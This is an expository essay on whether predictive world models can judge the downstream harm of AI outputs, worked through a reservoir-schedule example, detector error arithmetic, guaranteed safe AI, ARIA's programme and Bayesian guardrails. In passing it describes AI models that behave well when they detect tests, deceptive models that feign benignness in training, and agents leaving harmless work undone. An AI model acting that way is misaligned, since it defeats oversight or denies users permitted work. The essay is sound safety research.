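# Predictive world models as judges of the downstream harm of AI outputs

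## Why some harmful AI outputs cannot be recognised by reading them

Developers screen an AI system's answers, code and plans by having a person, a program or a second AI model read them and decide whether they are acceptable. This works when the harm is visible in the output, but less well when the output is ordinary-looking advice that does damage only after other people and machines have acted on it. For such cases, some researchers propose using a world model, a written or learned description that predicts what happens in the world after a given action. They would run the model forward from the output and label the output by the predicted result. AI safety researchers disagree about whether this can work and whether something simpler would do.

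In an invented example, a water company asks an AI assistant for a better operating schedule for a reservoir. The assistant proposes keeping the water level higher through the autumn, to leave more water for generating power in winter, and moving the yearly inspection of the spillway gates (which let surplus water past the dam) from September to November, when the crew is free. No level in the schedule exceeds the licensed maximum. In most years this causes no harm. But suppose October is wet, a large storm arrives before the inspection, and a gate sticks. At the old water level the operators would have had a day to free it, but now they have only a few hours. They don't free it in time, so water runs over the top of the dam, and the dam gives way above a town.

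An email written to trick people into revealing their banking details can be recognised as harmful by reading it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several language models requests for harmful outputs of this kind and had another language model read and score the responses. Such a judge makes mistakes, but the text contains the evidence it needs. The reservoir schedule, by contrast, contains no sentence that a reader could identify as dangerous. It does downstream harm, which is harm that an output causes through later events and not through anything visible in the output itself.

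The example is plausible. In the Chinese city of Ningbo, software built on an AI forecasting model already recommends how much reservoir water to release and store, with new figures every five minutes, and human dispatchers adjust the releases, according to Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks*. Dams also tend to fail in roughly the way the example supposes. Regan's *Combined Events*, a slide presentation from the dam-safety division of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, attributes most failures to unforeseen combinations of natural events, failures of other structures, and human decisions about maintenance, operation and staffing. One of its cases is the Swedish dam at Noppikoski, where the short explanation is too much rain, too little spillway capacity and a broken hoist. Bengt Skog of the company Korsnäs AB drew up a fuller explanation with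 fourteen items. Swollen brooks had cut the roads, so neither reinforcements nor lifting gear could get through. The telephone went dead and the power lines fell. Helicopters could not fly because it was night, and the helicopter radio reached only an air force base that closed on Saturdays. In ENR's *As Flood Season Settles In, Experts Shed Light on Dam Safety Problems*, the engineer Greg Baecher describes the usual cause of dam failures as flaws "that align in a malicious combination".

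South Fork Dam, which Regan also covers, is an even closer parallel to the problem of reading an output. Its owners lowered the crest by two feet so that carriages could pass, which left the spillway with about 72% of its designed capacity. Settlement after a poor rebuild reduced that to about 35%, and a fish screen in front of the spillway reduced it further to about 21%. Nothing in the wording of an order for a fish screen would show that it was dangerous. A good dam engineer might have objected to it, but only by predicting what the screen would do to the flow in a flood.

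### Neighbouring problems

Most of the available test data concerns other reasons why a reader can misjudge an output, such as its wording. *Read the Scene, Not the Script* (Wu, Quan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how alarming a request sounds from what would follow if a model fulfilled it, and reports that twelve open-weight models, all now old, often confused the two. The paper's example of a false alarm is the question "How to kill a Python process?", which models often refuse because it contains the word "kill".

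Missing context is another. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, built 600 office tasks in which an AI agent arranges something for a third person. In one of them a web page gives the temperature of a hot tub as 40 °C, while a different page records that the guest is 22 weeks pregnant and has advice to avoid water above 38 °C. Human annotators who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 from the harmful versions. General-purpose open-weight and flagship agents completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the conflict in one sentence, that fell to between 1.1% and 22%. (Proprietary models stayed at or below 3.6% throughout, some of them partly by leaving harmless work undone as well.)

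Anyone who puts two facts together can see the harm in the hot tub case. In the reservoir case, a reviewer who has the schedule, the licence, the maintenance log and fifty years of weather records still has to work out how one event would lead to another. A good score on tasks like the hot tub is therefore only weak evidence of how well a judge would do on tasks like the reservoir.

*Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "indirect harm" for negative consequences that are not immediately obvious. *DiscernBench* (2026), a test of AI agents in institutional settings, uses "hidden harm" for a damaging consequence of a request that sounds operationally reasonable. Both definitions depend on what a reader notices, which is less precise than defining the harm by how it comes about. Some harms also don't come from any single output. *Position* (2026), a paper on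 chatbots and their users' well-being, describes weeks of mounting reliance and social withdrawal that sometimes ended in emergency intervention, with "rarely a single catastrophic reply" behind them. A procedure that judges one output at a time is poorly suited to those cases, however good its predictions are.

### What the label is for

The need for a verdict on each output is clearest in a toy scenario from the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The Center is a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. Its scenario has four parts:

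- M is a powerful AI engineering assistant.
- x is a project description, and M(x) is the action that M suggests in response.
- D is a probability distribution over project descriptions, from which x comes.
- C is a catastrophe detector. It returns 1 if the action would result in large-scale harm and 0 if not.

The tail risk of M on D is P(C(M(x))), the probability that C returns 1 for an x drawn from D. In the reservoir case, x is the water company's request and M(x) is the schedule. "Catastrophic" means behaviour that must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth would count, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian would be undesirable without being catastrophic in this sense.

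The Center assumes that C takes too much compute to check everything M produces after training and block the bad outputs. It adds that blocking an output could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe action to fall back on. Developers therefore want to know the risk before release. The usual method is adversarial training, in which a team searches for inputs that make the system misbehave and trains it not to. This can fail because bad inputs may be too rare for the team to find even one, users may search harder than the team did, and a system with harmful aims may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test. The Center wants to estimate the probability of catastrophe without first finding an example.

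Even a very low rate of harmful outputs matters when a model answers many queries. Angell and colleagues describe a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That model would produce one harmful output a day on average, with about a 63% chance of at least one on any given day.

Estimation methods are improving. Angell and colleagues steer a model towards unsafe answers, then reweight samples from the steered version to estimate how often the original gives such answers. This takes 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) extends tail estimates to proprietary models that outsiders can access only through an interface, but its accuracy claims cover only probabilities large enough to check by direct sampling. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation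 for wide random MLPs* gives better estimates than random sampling for wide, untrained networks, but is still "a long way" from frontier models.

All of this work needs a rule for what counts as a bad output. Angell and colleagues used language models as judges and list the judges' fallibility as a limitation. The Alignment Research Center assumes that a detector, C, exists. Its researchers say in an appendix that they do not currently know how to build one with the properties they need, beyond a sketch in which a weaker, trusted AI examines the stronger one's proposals. The Center's later research plan, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, still calls for a function that assigns scores to model outputs "or perhaps states of the world". To score a state of the world, someone must first work out from the schedule what the valley will be like in November.

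The Center has not prioritised the detector, because it thinks it is more likely to fail to find good estimation methods than to fail to find a definition of catastrophe worth estimating. For downstream harm, the arithmetic of label errors gives some reason to doubt that the first failure is more likely.

### What label errors do to the estimate

Suppose that 1 output in 1,000,000 is catastrophic. C flags half of these, along with 1 harmless output in 10,000, which is a very low false-alarm rate for a classifier. If M produces 100 million outputs, 100 are catastrophic and C flags 50 of them. C also flags about 10,000 harmless outputs. The measured rate of catastrophic outputs is then 10,050 in 100 million, or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times too high. Only about 1 flag in 200 marks a catastrophic output.

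In general, if p is the true rate, r the share of catastrophes that C catches and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags, then

measured rate = r·p + f·(1 − p).

When p is tiny, the second term is much larger than the first unless f is even smaller than p. In the example, false alarms would outnumber true ones until f fell to about 1 in 2,000,000.

Anyone who knows r and f can correct for the errors by solving the equation for p, but they must know f very precisely. A 1% error in f moves the corrected estimate by about two in a million, which is twice p itself. Measuring f to within 1% requires counting about 10,000 false alarms. That takes about 100 million harmless outputs already labelled correctly by some other source, and anyone with such a source would hardly need C.

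Comparing two systems is only slightly easier than measuring one. If a second assistant were ten times as dangerous as the first, with 1,000 catastrophic outputs in 100 million, C would raise about 10,500 flags instead of 10,050. A slightly different mix of harmless answers could produce the same increase. The Alignment Research Center hopes to tell benign systems from deceptive ones, which only pretend to be benign during training, by the deceptive systems' occasional slips. It concedes that the comparison fails if false alarms are more common than the slips.

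Missed catastrophes distort the estimate in a different way, and how badly depends on which ones C misses. If C misses half of them at random, the estimate of true catastrophes is half what it should be, and doubling it is a reasonable correction. But suppose that of the 100 catastrophic outputs, 50 have their harm in the text and 50 are like the reservoir schedule, and that C catches all of the first 50 and none of the others. C still catches half, but the downstream class contributes nothing to the estimate. Taking more samples does not help, and neither does better sampling, because the method of Angell and colleagues multiplies each sample's weight by its label, so an output labelled 0 adds nothing to the sum whatever its weight.

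The problem gets worse once developers act on the estimated rate of catastrophe. The Center plans to train the model until that rate is acceptably small. Training against this C could remove the 50 visible catastrophes and bring the count of true positives to zero while the other 50 remained. A detector with even a small chance of catching each kind of catastrophe would still give developers something to measure, and the Center says it can tolerate a low probability of detection as long as it isn't zero.

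### Checking an output and checking its outcome

One way to catch harmful outputs that cannot be recognised by reading them is to judge what they lead to. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) distinguish input-output relations from input-outcome relations. "No lake level in the schedule exceeds the licensed maximum" is a condition on the output. A short program can test it from the schedule alone, and the schedule passes. "Water does not run over the top of the dam" is a condition on the outcome, and nobody can test it without some account of rain, rivers, gates and repair crews. The requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice is also a condition on the outcome because, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, whether advice harms anyone may depend in complicated ways on diverse facts about the world.

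Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, is a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier to give quantitative guarantees. The world model describes the rain and gates, and may be anything from a trained black-box simulator to a set of equations that engineers have checked against physics. The safety specification defines precisely which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier is a procedure that proves, or at least bounds, how likely an action is to satisfy the specification, given the world model.

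A world model predicts one step at a time. Sun and colleagues write the basic operation as ŝ(t+1) = Φ(s(t), a(t)), where the model Φ predicts the next state from the present state s and an action a. For the reservoir, the state might include the lake level, the wetness of the ground and the condition of each gate, and a step might be an hour. Feeding each predicted state back into the model produces a rollout, which is one predicted sequence of events, such as one possible autumn. Running ten thousand rollouts with different weather and faults gives the share of autumns in which the model predicts that the dam fails. The steps need not be numerical. Sun and colleagues have a language model write events that could follow from a piece of advice, then events that could follow from those, each with a rough grade for likelihood, severity and time horizon. They acknowledge that their framework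 does not model the uncertainty in these chains, which is a serious gap when estimating the probability of a rare, severe outcome (a tail risk).

Rollouts also expose a problem with C's label, which is either 1 or 0 even though an action may only raise the odds of disaster. The reservoir schedule might run for thirty years without incident before the dam fails in the thirty-first. To turn odds into a verdict, somebody has to choose a cut-off, for example that the yearly chance of the dam failing must stay below 1 in 100,000, and simulation cannot supply that figure. Dalrymple and colleagues would put such limits into the specification, and think that society should ideally settle them by collective deliberation.

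The verifier's conclusions hold only for the world model it is given. If a model of Noppikoski includes rain, a spillway and a hoist but omits the roads and the telephone, the verifier may return a valid bound that doesn't account for them. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone does not establish that a world model is safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can also lead to unsafe decisions.

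Four disputes bear on whether predictive world models can judge the downstream harm of AI outputs. The first is whether judging distant harm requires prediction, or whether closely examining an output and the reasons behind it is enough. The second is whether to trust a model's predictions about catastrophes that nobody has observed. The third is whether its judgments hold for outputs that an AI system has selected because they pass. The fourth is whether the predictor is itself dangerous, since a model that can predict how a dam will fail may also be able to help cause the failure.

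## The case for simulating consequences in a formal world model

Dalrymple and colleagues make the most developed argument for predicting outcomes in their case for guaranteed safe AI. They argue that without a world model, developers can check what the reservoir schedule contains but not what it will cause.

Testing only partly fills the gap. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, it probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as traffic stays the same. But other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them, and then the estimate would no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the use of powerful AI to create unfamiliar situations, which makes tests a poor basis for guarantees about the distant future. A water company could follow the assistant's schedules for ten years without a flood and still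 have little evidence about whether they would prevent one in the eleventh year.

Another idea is to forbid the assistant from giving advice it believes is harmful. Checking this would require reliably reading an AI system's beliefs, which is hard when its inner workings are opaque. The rule would also allow the reservoir schedule if the assistant had never worked out what a stuck gate would do in November.

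Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require a world model that covers every future effect relevant to the safety specification and is conservative where feasible. Formally, the model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because the evidence may not support a single probability. For a gate that has never faced a large flood, the model might put the chance of sticking anywhere between 1% and 5%. The verifier must then show that the schedule is acceptable across the whole range.

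### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues sort world models into six levels, ordered by how much safety each would provide if it worked. Levels 2 and 3 use probabilistic causal models, which specify what influences what, and with what probability. The last column applies each level to the reservoir.

| Level | World model | What it would and would not assure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the design of the AI system. | Tests show how the assistant behaved on past requests. Nothing predicts what a new schedule will do to the valley. |
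| 1 | A trained black-box simulator. | It gives a predicted failure rate, but nobody can inspect the reasons or see whether it leaves out the roads. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models. People test it by checking that it gives enough credence to models that humans have made. | Engineers can confirm that it takes their flood equations seriously. This says little about matters with no established model, such as what a repair crew does at night. |
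| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. | Experts can correct wrong or missing causes, if they think to look for them. |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of the laws of physics. | The water and concrete behave as predicted, given the right starting conditions. The proof does not reveal a hoist that is already cracked. |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world. | "No level exceeds the licensed maximum" can pass. "The dam holds" cannot, because in some possible world it rains hard enough. |

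The top levels of this scale are less useful for judging downstream harm than they look. Level 5 removes the need to trust a model, but only for claims that are true whatever the world is like, so it can only check conditions on the output. Level 4 has a gap, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. Even a perfect model of physics would not be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics.

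A single system can use different levels for different parts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest very strong models for engineered parts such as sensors, and weaker ones for interactions with people. For the reservoir, that might mean Level 4 for the flow of water, Level 3 for the gates and Level 1 or 2 for the crew. But if the dam's survival depends on the crew, the guarantee can be no more reliable than the model of the crew.

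Engineers already write adequate models by hand for some aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will work for systems that deal directly with people, economies or ecosystems, and they expect machines to do most of the modelling there. A language model could write the world model as a program that people can read, but making it predict accurately would be hard. Machines could also learn a probability distribution over many candidate theories from data. The cautious predictors in the next section are based on this approach.

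### Baseline, horizon and threshold

A rollout ends in a predicted state of the valley. To turn that state into a label, someone has to choose a baseline to compare it with, a time horizon and a threshold for acceptable risk.

The baseline matters most when the existing arrangement is dangerous. Suppose, in a variant of the example, that the old schedule kept the lake full in spring, when melting snow can overfill it. The assistant's schedule lowers the lake in spring and keeps it high in autumn. In 100,000 simulated years, the dam fails 30 times under the old schedule and 10 times under the new one. If the limit is 1 failure in 100,000 years, a detector labels the new schedule catastrophic. The company then goes back to the old schedule, under which the dam fails three times as often.

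Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure harm against a default action, such as leaving a patient untreated. Writing U for how well things turn out for the person affected, and E for the average over everything that might happen, their definitions amount to

expected harm = E[max(0, U(default) − U(action))]

expected benefit = E[max(0, U(action) − U(default))].

Each comparison holds the circumstances fixed, such as the patient or the year's weather. Benefit minus harm equals the overall change in expected utility, so two actions with the same overall change can do very different amounts of harm.

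The paper's example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. A second treatment also has an 80% survival rate, but it cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Half of the patients it kills would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is zero.

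The same thing can happen at the reservoir. If all 10 failures under the new schedule come in years when the old schedule would have destroyed the dam too, the harm is zero and the benefit is 20 in 100,000. If the old schedule fails only in spring floods and the new one only in autumn storms, in different years, the harm is 10 in 100,000 and the benefit is 30. The overall improvement is the same, but in the second case some people drown who would have been safe under the old schedule.

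A world model can distinguish these cases by running both schedules against the same rain, faults and crew. Failure counts cannot, and historical records don't help because each year happens only once, under one schedule. Richens and colleagues make the general point that outcome statistics do not determine what would have happened otherwise, and that working this out requires knowledge of the causal mechanism. This is a reason to prefer an explicit causal model to a black-box simulator that only reproduces the right failure rates.

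A default action has an awkward consequence, however. If the default is to keep the old schedule, then advice to keep the old schedule does no harm by definition, however likely the dam is to fail. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, raise the same problem with a doctor who follows the clinical guidelines and whose patient has a rare, severe allergic reaction. They use a default utility instead, which is a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. On their definition, an action harms someone if

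- the outcome is worse for that person than the default utility, and
- taking this action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one.

For strict harm, they add that the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

Their test of causation can hold some facts as they actually were while changing the action. This matters when an action prevents a greater harm. In their example, a self-driving car finds a stationary car ahead and steers into the safety fence, injuring its driver, Bob, less severely than doing nothing would have. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, the car harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Bob replies that he could have swerved if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the car did strictly harm him.

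Suppose the new schedule lowers the lake in spring and floods some farmland, in a year when the old schedule would have destroyed the dam. Dry fields have a utility of 1, flooded fields 0.5 and a broken dam 0, and the default is 1. With the dam's survival held fixed, the old schedule would have left the fields dry, so the new schedule caused the flooding and harmed the farmers. It did not strictly harm them, because the old schedule would have been worse. But if a third schedule would have protected both the fields and the dam, choosing the new one over it was strictly harmful, so the verdict depends on which alternatives the model includes.

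Dalrymple and colleagues start from a simplified version of this definition, but they say that implementing it in a complex world model would be "to put it mildly, a challenge". One difficulty is computation. Beckers and colleagues concede that deciding whether harm occurred is intractable in general, but they expect the relevant models to have few variables. Richens and colleagues object that this excludes many machine learning models, including their own model of drug doses, which, like lake levels, can take any value in a range.

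Judging each proposal against the arrangement it would replace also lets small increases in risk add up. At South Fork Dam, the fish screen was the last of several changes that together removed almost four-fifths of the spillway's capacity. A sensible detector would probably report both that the new reservoir schedule is safer than the old one and that it still exceeds the limit.

The limit means little without a time horizon. A rate of 10 failures per 100,000 years is a 0.01% chance of failure over one year but about 0.5% over fifty. A simulation that starts in September and stops after a month never reaches the November inspection. A single number also doesn't cover every kind of accident. Dalrymple and colleagues refer to societal risk curves, which set how often events of each size may happen.

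### Whether the world is too complex to model

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex, or too chaotic, for anyone to build an accurate enough model. Their main answer is that a world model should state its own uncertainty and the verifier should take it into account, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. They illustrate this with a simple bound. Suppose the verifier proves that a plan is safe for n steps in the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step. Then the plan is safe in the real world with probability at least

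(1 − ε)^n.

If the error rate ε is 0.001 and the number of steps n is 1,000, the bound is about 37%. Raising it to 99% over the same number of steps requires an ε of about 0.00001. At one step per hour, 1,000 steps cover about six weeks. Covering the whole autumn takes about 2,200 steps, and with ε at 0.001 the bound drops to 11%.

The 37% is a lower bound on safety, and the dam would very likely do much better, because most modelling errors are harmless, such as a forecast of light rain on a dry day. But a guarantee can cover only what someone can prove, and the standard for catastrophes is far higher than 99%. For this bound alone to support a limit of 1 failure in 100,000 years, ε would have to be about one in a billion per hourly step.

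It is also unclear how ε would be estimated. If errors were independent, showing with 95% confidence that ε is below 0.00001 would take about 300,000 correct hourly predictions in a row, or 34 years of records. Showing that it is below one in a billion would take about 300,000 years. But many important errors are not independent. For example, a model that omits the road to the dam omits it at every step. Dividing time into steps doesn't help to estimate how likely such a structural error is.

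One way to limit the damage is to predict over a shorter period. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a short time, then shutting it down or moving it to a safe mode unless it passes a new check. Nora Ammann, one of their co-authors, develops the idea in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. In one design, an advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more cautious one stands by. The verifier only has to show that the cautious controller could still return the system to safety a couple of steps ahead. With ε at 0.001, the bound over two steps is 99.8%.

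Repeated checks provide fresh measurements, and a monitor can switch to the backup when events depart from the predictions. The probabilities still multiply, so the chance that 1,000 hourly guarantees in a row all hold could be as low as 37%. Repeated checks would work well for software that moves the gates every hour, but less well for advice about when to inspect them. To confirm in September that the operators could still recover from a stuck gate, the verifier has to predict what they could do if a storm came in October, which is the kind of long-range prediction the design was supposed to avoid.

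#### People as sets of possible behaviours

Human behaviour is the hardest part to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of it could be both highly accurate and easy to understand. They propose listing the things each person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to prove the plan safe for every item on the list. Ammann, responding to critics, calls such a model a sound overapproximation, which may be vague but must not exclude anything that could happen. For example, a claim that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true and useful without giving the exact temperature.

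This method works well for some questions about the reservoir. If the model allows the repair crew to arrive at any time or not at all, the verifier has to cover the case where nobody comes, so it approves only schedules under which the dam survives a stuck gate without help. That rule would have been right about Noppikoski without anyone having to foresee the closed air base. But operators can also make things worse, for example by closing a working gate during a flood. If the model allows that, perhaps no schedule passes, including the old one. If the modeller leaves it out, the guarantee depends on a judgment about what operators will never do.

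Ammann's own example from biology has a similar drawback. She proposes guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people by checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which avoids simulating a whole body. The test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. That may be acceptable for a DNA synthesis company, but an adviser on reservoirs would be useless if it rejected everything.

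Ammann accepts limits of this kind. She thinks the approach suits fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. She considers it less suited to problems that depend on what particular individuals do, and not promising for making chatbots safe. Critics doubt that it will work even in many of the favourable cases, for reasons covered in a later section. The approach suits the reservoir only in part, because water and gates are well understood but the crew is a handful of individuals whose choices do not average out.

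#### What a capable planner would prove

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI can become dangerous enough to carry out many of the most worrying scenarios, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. Those scenarios involve a system that can devise complicated plans and carry them out reliably, which would require it to predict the world well.

This is a fair answer to someone who fears AI takeover and also holds that nobody can predict anything important, but it does not show that people could obtain such a model. The planner's knowledge might exist only as billions of numbers inside a neural network, which would make it a Level 1 model at best. The developers would also have to get that knowledge from a system they don't trust. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy may sometimes trade off against ease of understanding.

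Their better argument for models that people can audit is that a description of the world is often simpler than a good strategy for acting in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a program that plays chess well is very hard to understand. They regard it as an open empirical question how often this holds elsewhere. It plausibly holds for water flowing through a gate, but nobody has written a similarly short set of rules for how a repair crew behaves.

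Successful planning also takes less knowledge than a safety guarantee does. A planner needs only one route to its goal and can correct course along the way, as a driver can cross a city without predicting the traffic. A verifier has to cover every route to disaster before anyone acts. And the argument applies only to AI that plans the harm it causes. The reservoir assistant would flood the valley through an oversight, so its ability to cause a disaster doesn't show that anyone could have predicted it.

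Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They say that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a specification holds, then presumably nobody can ensure it at all. That seems right for guarantees, but a method that takes less work might still reduce the risk more than a world model would. One example is a rule that nobody may postpone a gate inspection past the start of the flood season.

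### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed the programme and was its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI whose job would be "to fully understand the real-world interactions and consequences" of another AI agent and to keep that agent within agreed limits for a particular use. ARIA wanted guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. The Next Web (2024) reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate the method in one domain by the end of the programme, with electricity grids and supply chains as candidates.

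The original plan had three parts: mathematical tools, machine learning to build AI systems that could use them, and applications. ARIA dropped the machine learning part in November 2025, shortly before the application deadline. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities the programme meant to fund would therefore probably arrive anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no team would be selected. The £18 million set aside for the machine learning part went to the tools, which would now cover software, hardware and multi-agent AI systems as well as the control of physical equipment. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

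ARIA next changed the applications, announcing on its *Safeguarded AI* page a shift towards cybersecurity and the cancellation of a planned second call for projects that control physical systems. Projects from the first call continue. One project team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved. ARIA had hoped to show that access to AI through a gatekeeper would be much less risky than access through a general chat interface. It now says rapid progress has falsified the hypothesis that developers might not make AI with dangerous uses openly available. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple remains as technical adviser.

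In *Safeguarded AI*, the second programme thesis (May 2026), Ammann adds a political reason: timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. It builds on HACMS, an earlier American military research programme whose formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Formally verifying large systems used to take too much labour, but AI can now do much of the work. Physical systems remain a later goal, and possible applications include water operations.

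The programme has not shown whether modelling open-ended consequences works. ARIA cancelled the larger trials on physical systems before they began, and its stated reasons for the changes concern the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. Its new priorities avoid the hardest part, which is modelling the outside world. A verifier needs to know little about that world to check a firewall, because people design the software and protocols around it, and much of its specification concerns which messages it lets through. AI that is good at proofs makes this verification easier, but it does not predict which roads will flood.

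The second thesis keeps some of the original ambition. Under it, specifications could limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, which builds a baseline into the rule. For a reservoir, somebody would still have to decide whether "doing nothing" means keeping the old schedule or leaving the gates alone. Another hope is to improve models of the climate, epidemics and the economy. Because causes in these areas are uncertain and evidence is mixed, Ammann suggests that checks may have to establish consistency instead of correctness. A consistency check would catch a flood model that contradicts itself or its stated assumptions. But it could pass two models that disagree about whether the dam fails, and a detector can't reliably label the schedule without a way to determine which model is right.

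## The case for a cautious learned predictor

Two flood models can fit the same records and still give different predictions about whether the dam will fail. One answer is to keep both, weight each by how well it explains the records, and block the schedule if any reasonably plausible model predicts disaster. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a rule can guarantee. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal with Dalrymple and others. He later founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a cautious predictor of this kind.

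The rule would work as a guardrail, a check that blocks an action when its predicted probability of harm exceeds a threshold. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that ordinary safety tests are only spot checks, which a dangerous system may pass. A guardrail would assess each action just before the system takes it. The Alignment Research Center assumes that its catastrophe detector is too slow for this. Bengio and his co-authors hope to make the checks fast enough by training a neural network to estimate the probabilities.

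The paper argues for a learned judge because nobody can write down every danger in advance. Developers would only need to supply a process that produces data about harm, not a formula for it, though the paper leaves that process to future work. If a rule such as "do not endanger the town" is ambiguous, the system can keep considering several interpretations of it.

### A committee that cannot agree

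Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which. Each member estimates the probability that an action will cause harm. Averaging the estimates works if the majority agrees with the correct member, but the average can be far too low if the correct member is in the minority. Taking the highest estimate avoids this, because the true probability cannot be above it.

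Real theories are not equally plausible. A theory here is one complete hypothesis about how the world produces the observed data, and its posterior is its probability after taking the data into account:

posterior ∝ prior × probability of the data under the theory.

A theory's prior is its probability before the data, and the posteriors of all the theories add up to 1. Suppose three theories of the reservoir remain.

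| Theory | Posterior | Chance that the new schedule leads to dam failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dam is as sound as its records suggest. | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 |
| The gates stick more often than the records suggest. | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.0008 |
| The foundation has a hidden flaw that months of high water would open. | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

The schedule's average risk is the sum of the last column, about 0.011. More than 90% of it comes from the foundation theory, so averaging does take the minority theory into account. The average is about a hundred times what the risk would be if the dam were certainly sound. But if the foundation is flawed, the risk is 0.5, about 46 times the average.

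### Bounds from independent data

The simpler of the paper's two main results applies when observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The bound is the harm probability of the theory with the largest product of posterior and harm probability. In the table, that is the foundation theory, so the bound is 0.5.

The proof assumes that the true theory has a prior above zero and that no two theories predict exactly the same observations. Enough data will then give the true theory the highest posterior. After that, another theory can match or beat the true theory's product of posterior and harm probability only if it predicts at least as high a probability of harm. The theory that the rule selects therefore never gives a lower harm probability than the true theory does.

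The theorem does not establish how much data is enough. Suppose the foundation theory had a posterior of 0.001 instead of 0.02. Its product would be 0.0005, less than the sticking-gate theory's 0.0008, so the rule would return 0.01. If the foundation were flawed, that bound would be fifty times too low.

Gathering enough data can take a long time. Each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by, on average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two theories predict that observation. Suppose the sound-dam theory implies that a gate sticks in 1 test out of 100, the sticking-gate theory implies 1 in 20, and the sticking-gate theory is right. Starting from the posteriors in the table, the two theories would become equally probable after about 60 tests on average, which would take 60 years at one test a year.

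### Bounds when the data depend on earlier decisions

Reservoir records are not independent draws. Operators lower the lake after a wet month, the climate changes, and a company that follows an assistant's schedules will collect different data from one that doesn't. Then the true theory may never have the highest posterior. Bengio and colleagues rely on the weaker fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

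This holds because the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not rise on average when the true theory is generating the data. The paper compares the reciprocal to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the price had more than a 1 in 20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, investors could expect to profit by buying now and selling if it reached that level. The chance must therefore be 1 in 20 or less. The reciprocal rises twentyfold when the posterior falls to a twentieth of the theory's prior, so there is at most a 5% chance that the posterior ever drops below that level.

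The guardrail uses this fact to decide which theories count as plausible. It ranks them from most to least probable and keeps each theory whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps.

In the reservoir example, the sound-dam theory always stays. The sticking-gate theory has 0.08 out of a running total of 0.98, or about 0.082, and the foundation theory has 0.02 out of 1. If α is 0.05, the foundation theory drops out and the bound is 0.01. If α is 0.01, all three stay and the bound is 0.5. The bound of 0.01 is slightly below the average of 0.011, so acting on the worst plausible theory can be less cautious than averaging if the standard for "plausible" is too strict.

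The guarantee requires that

α < δ × (prior on the true theory).

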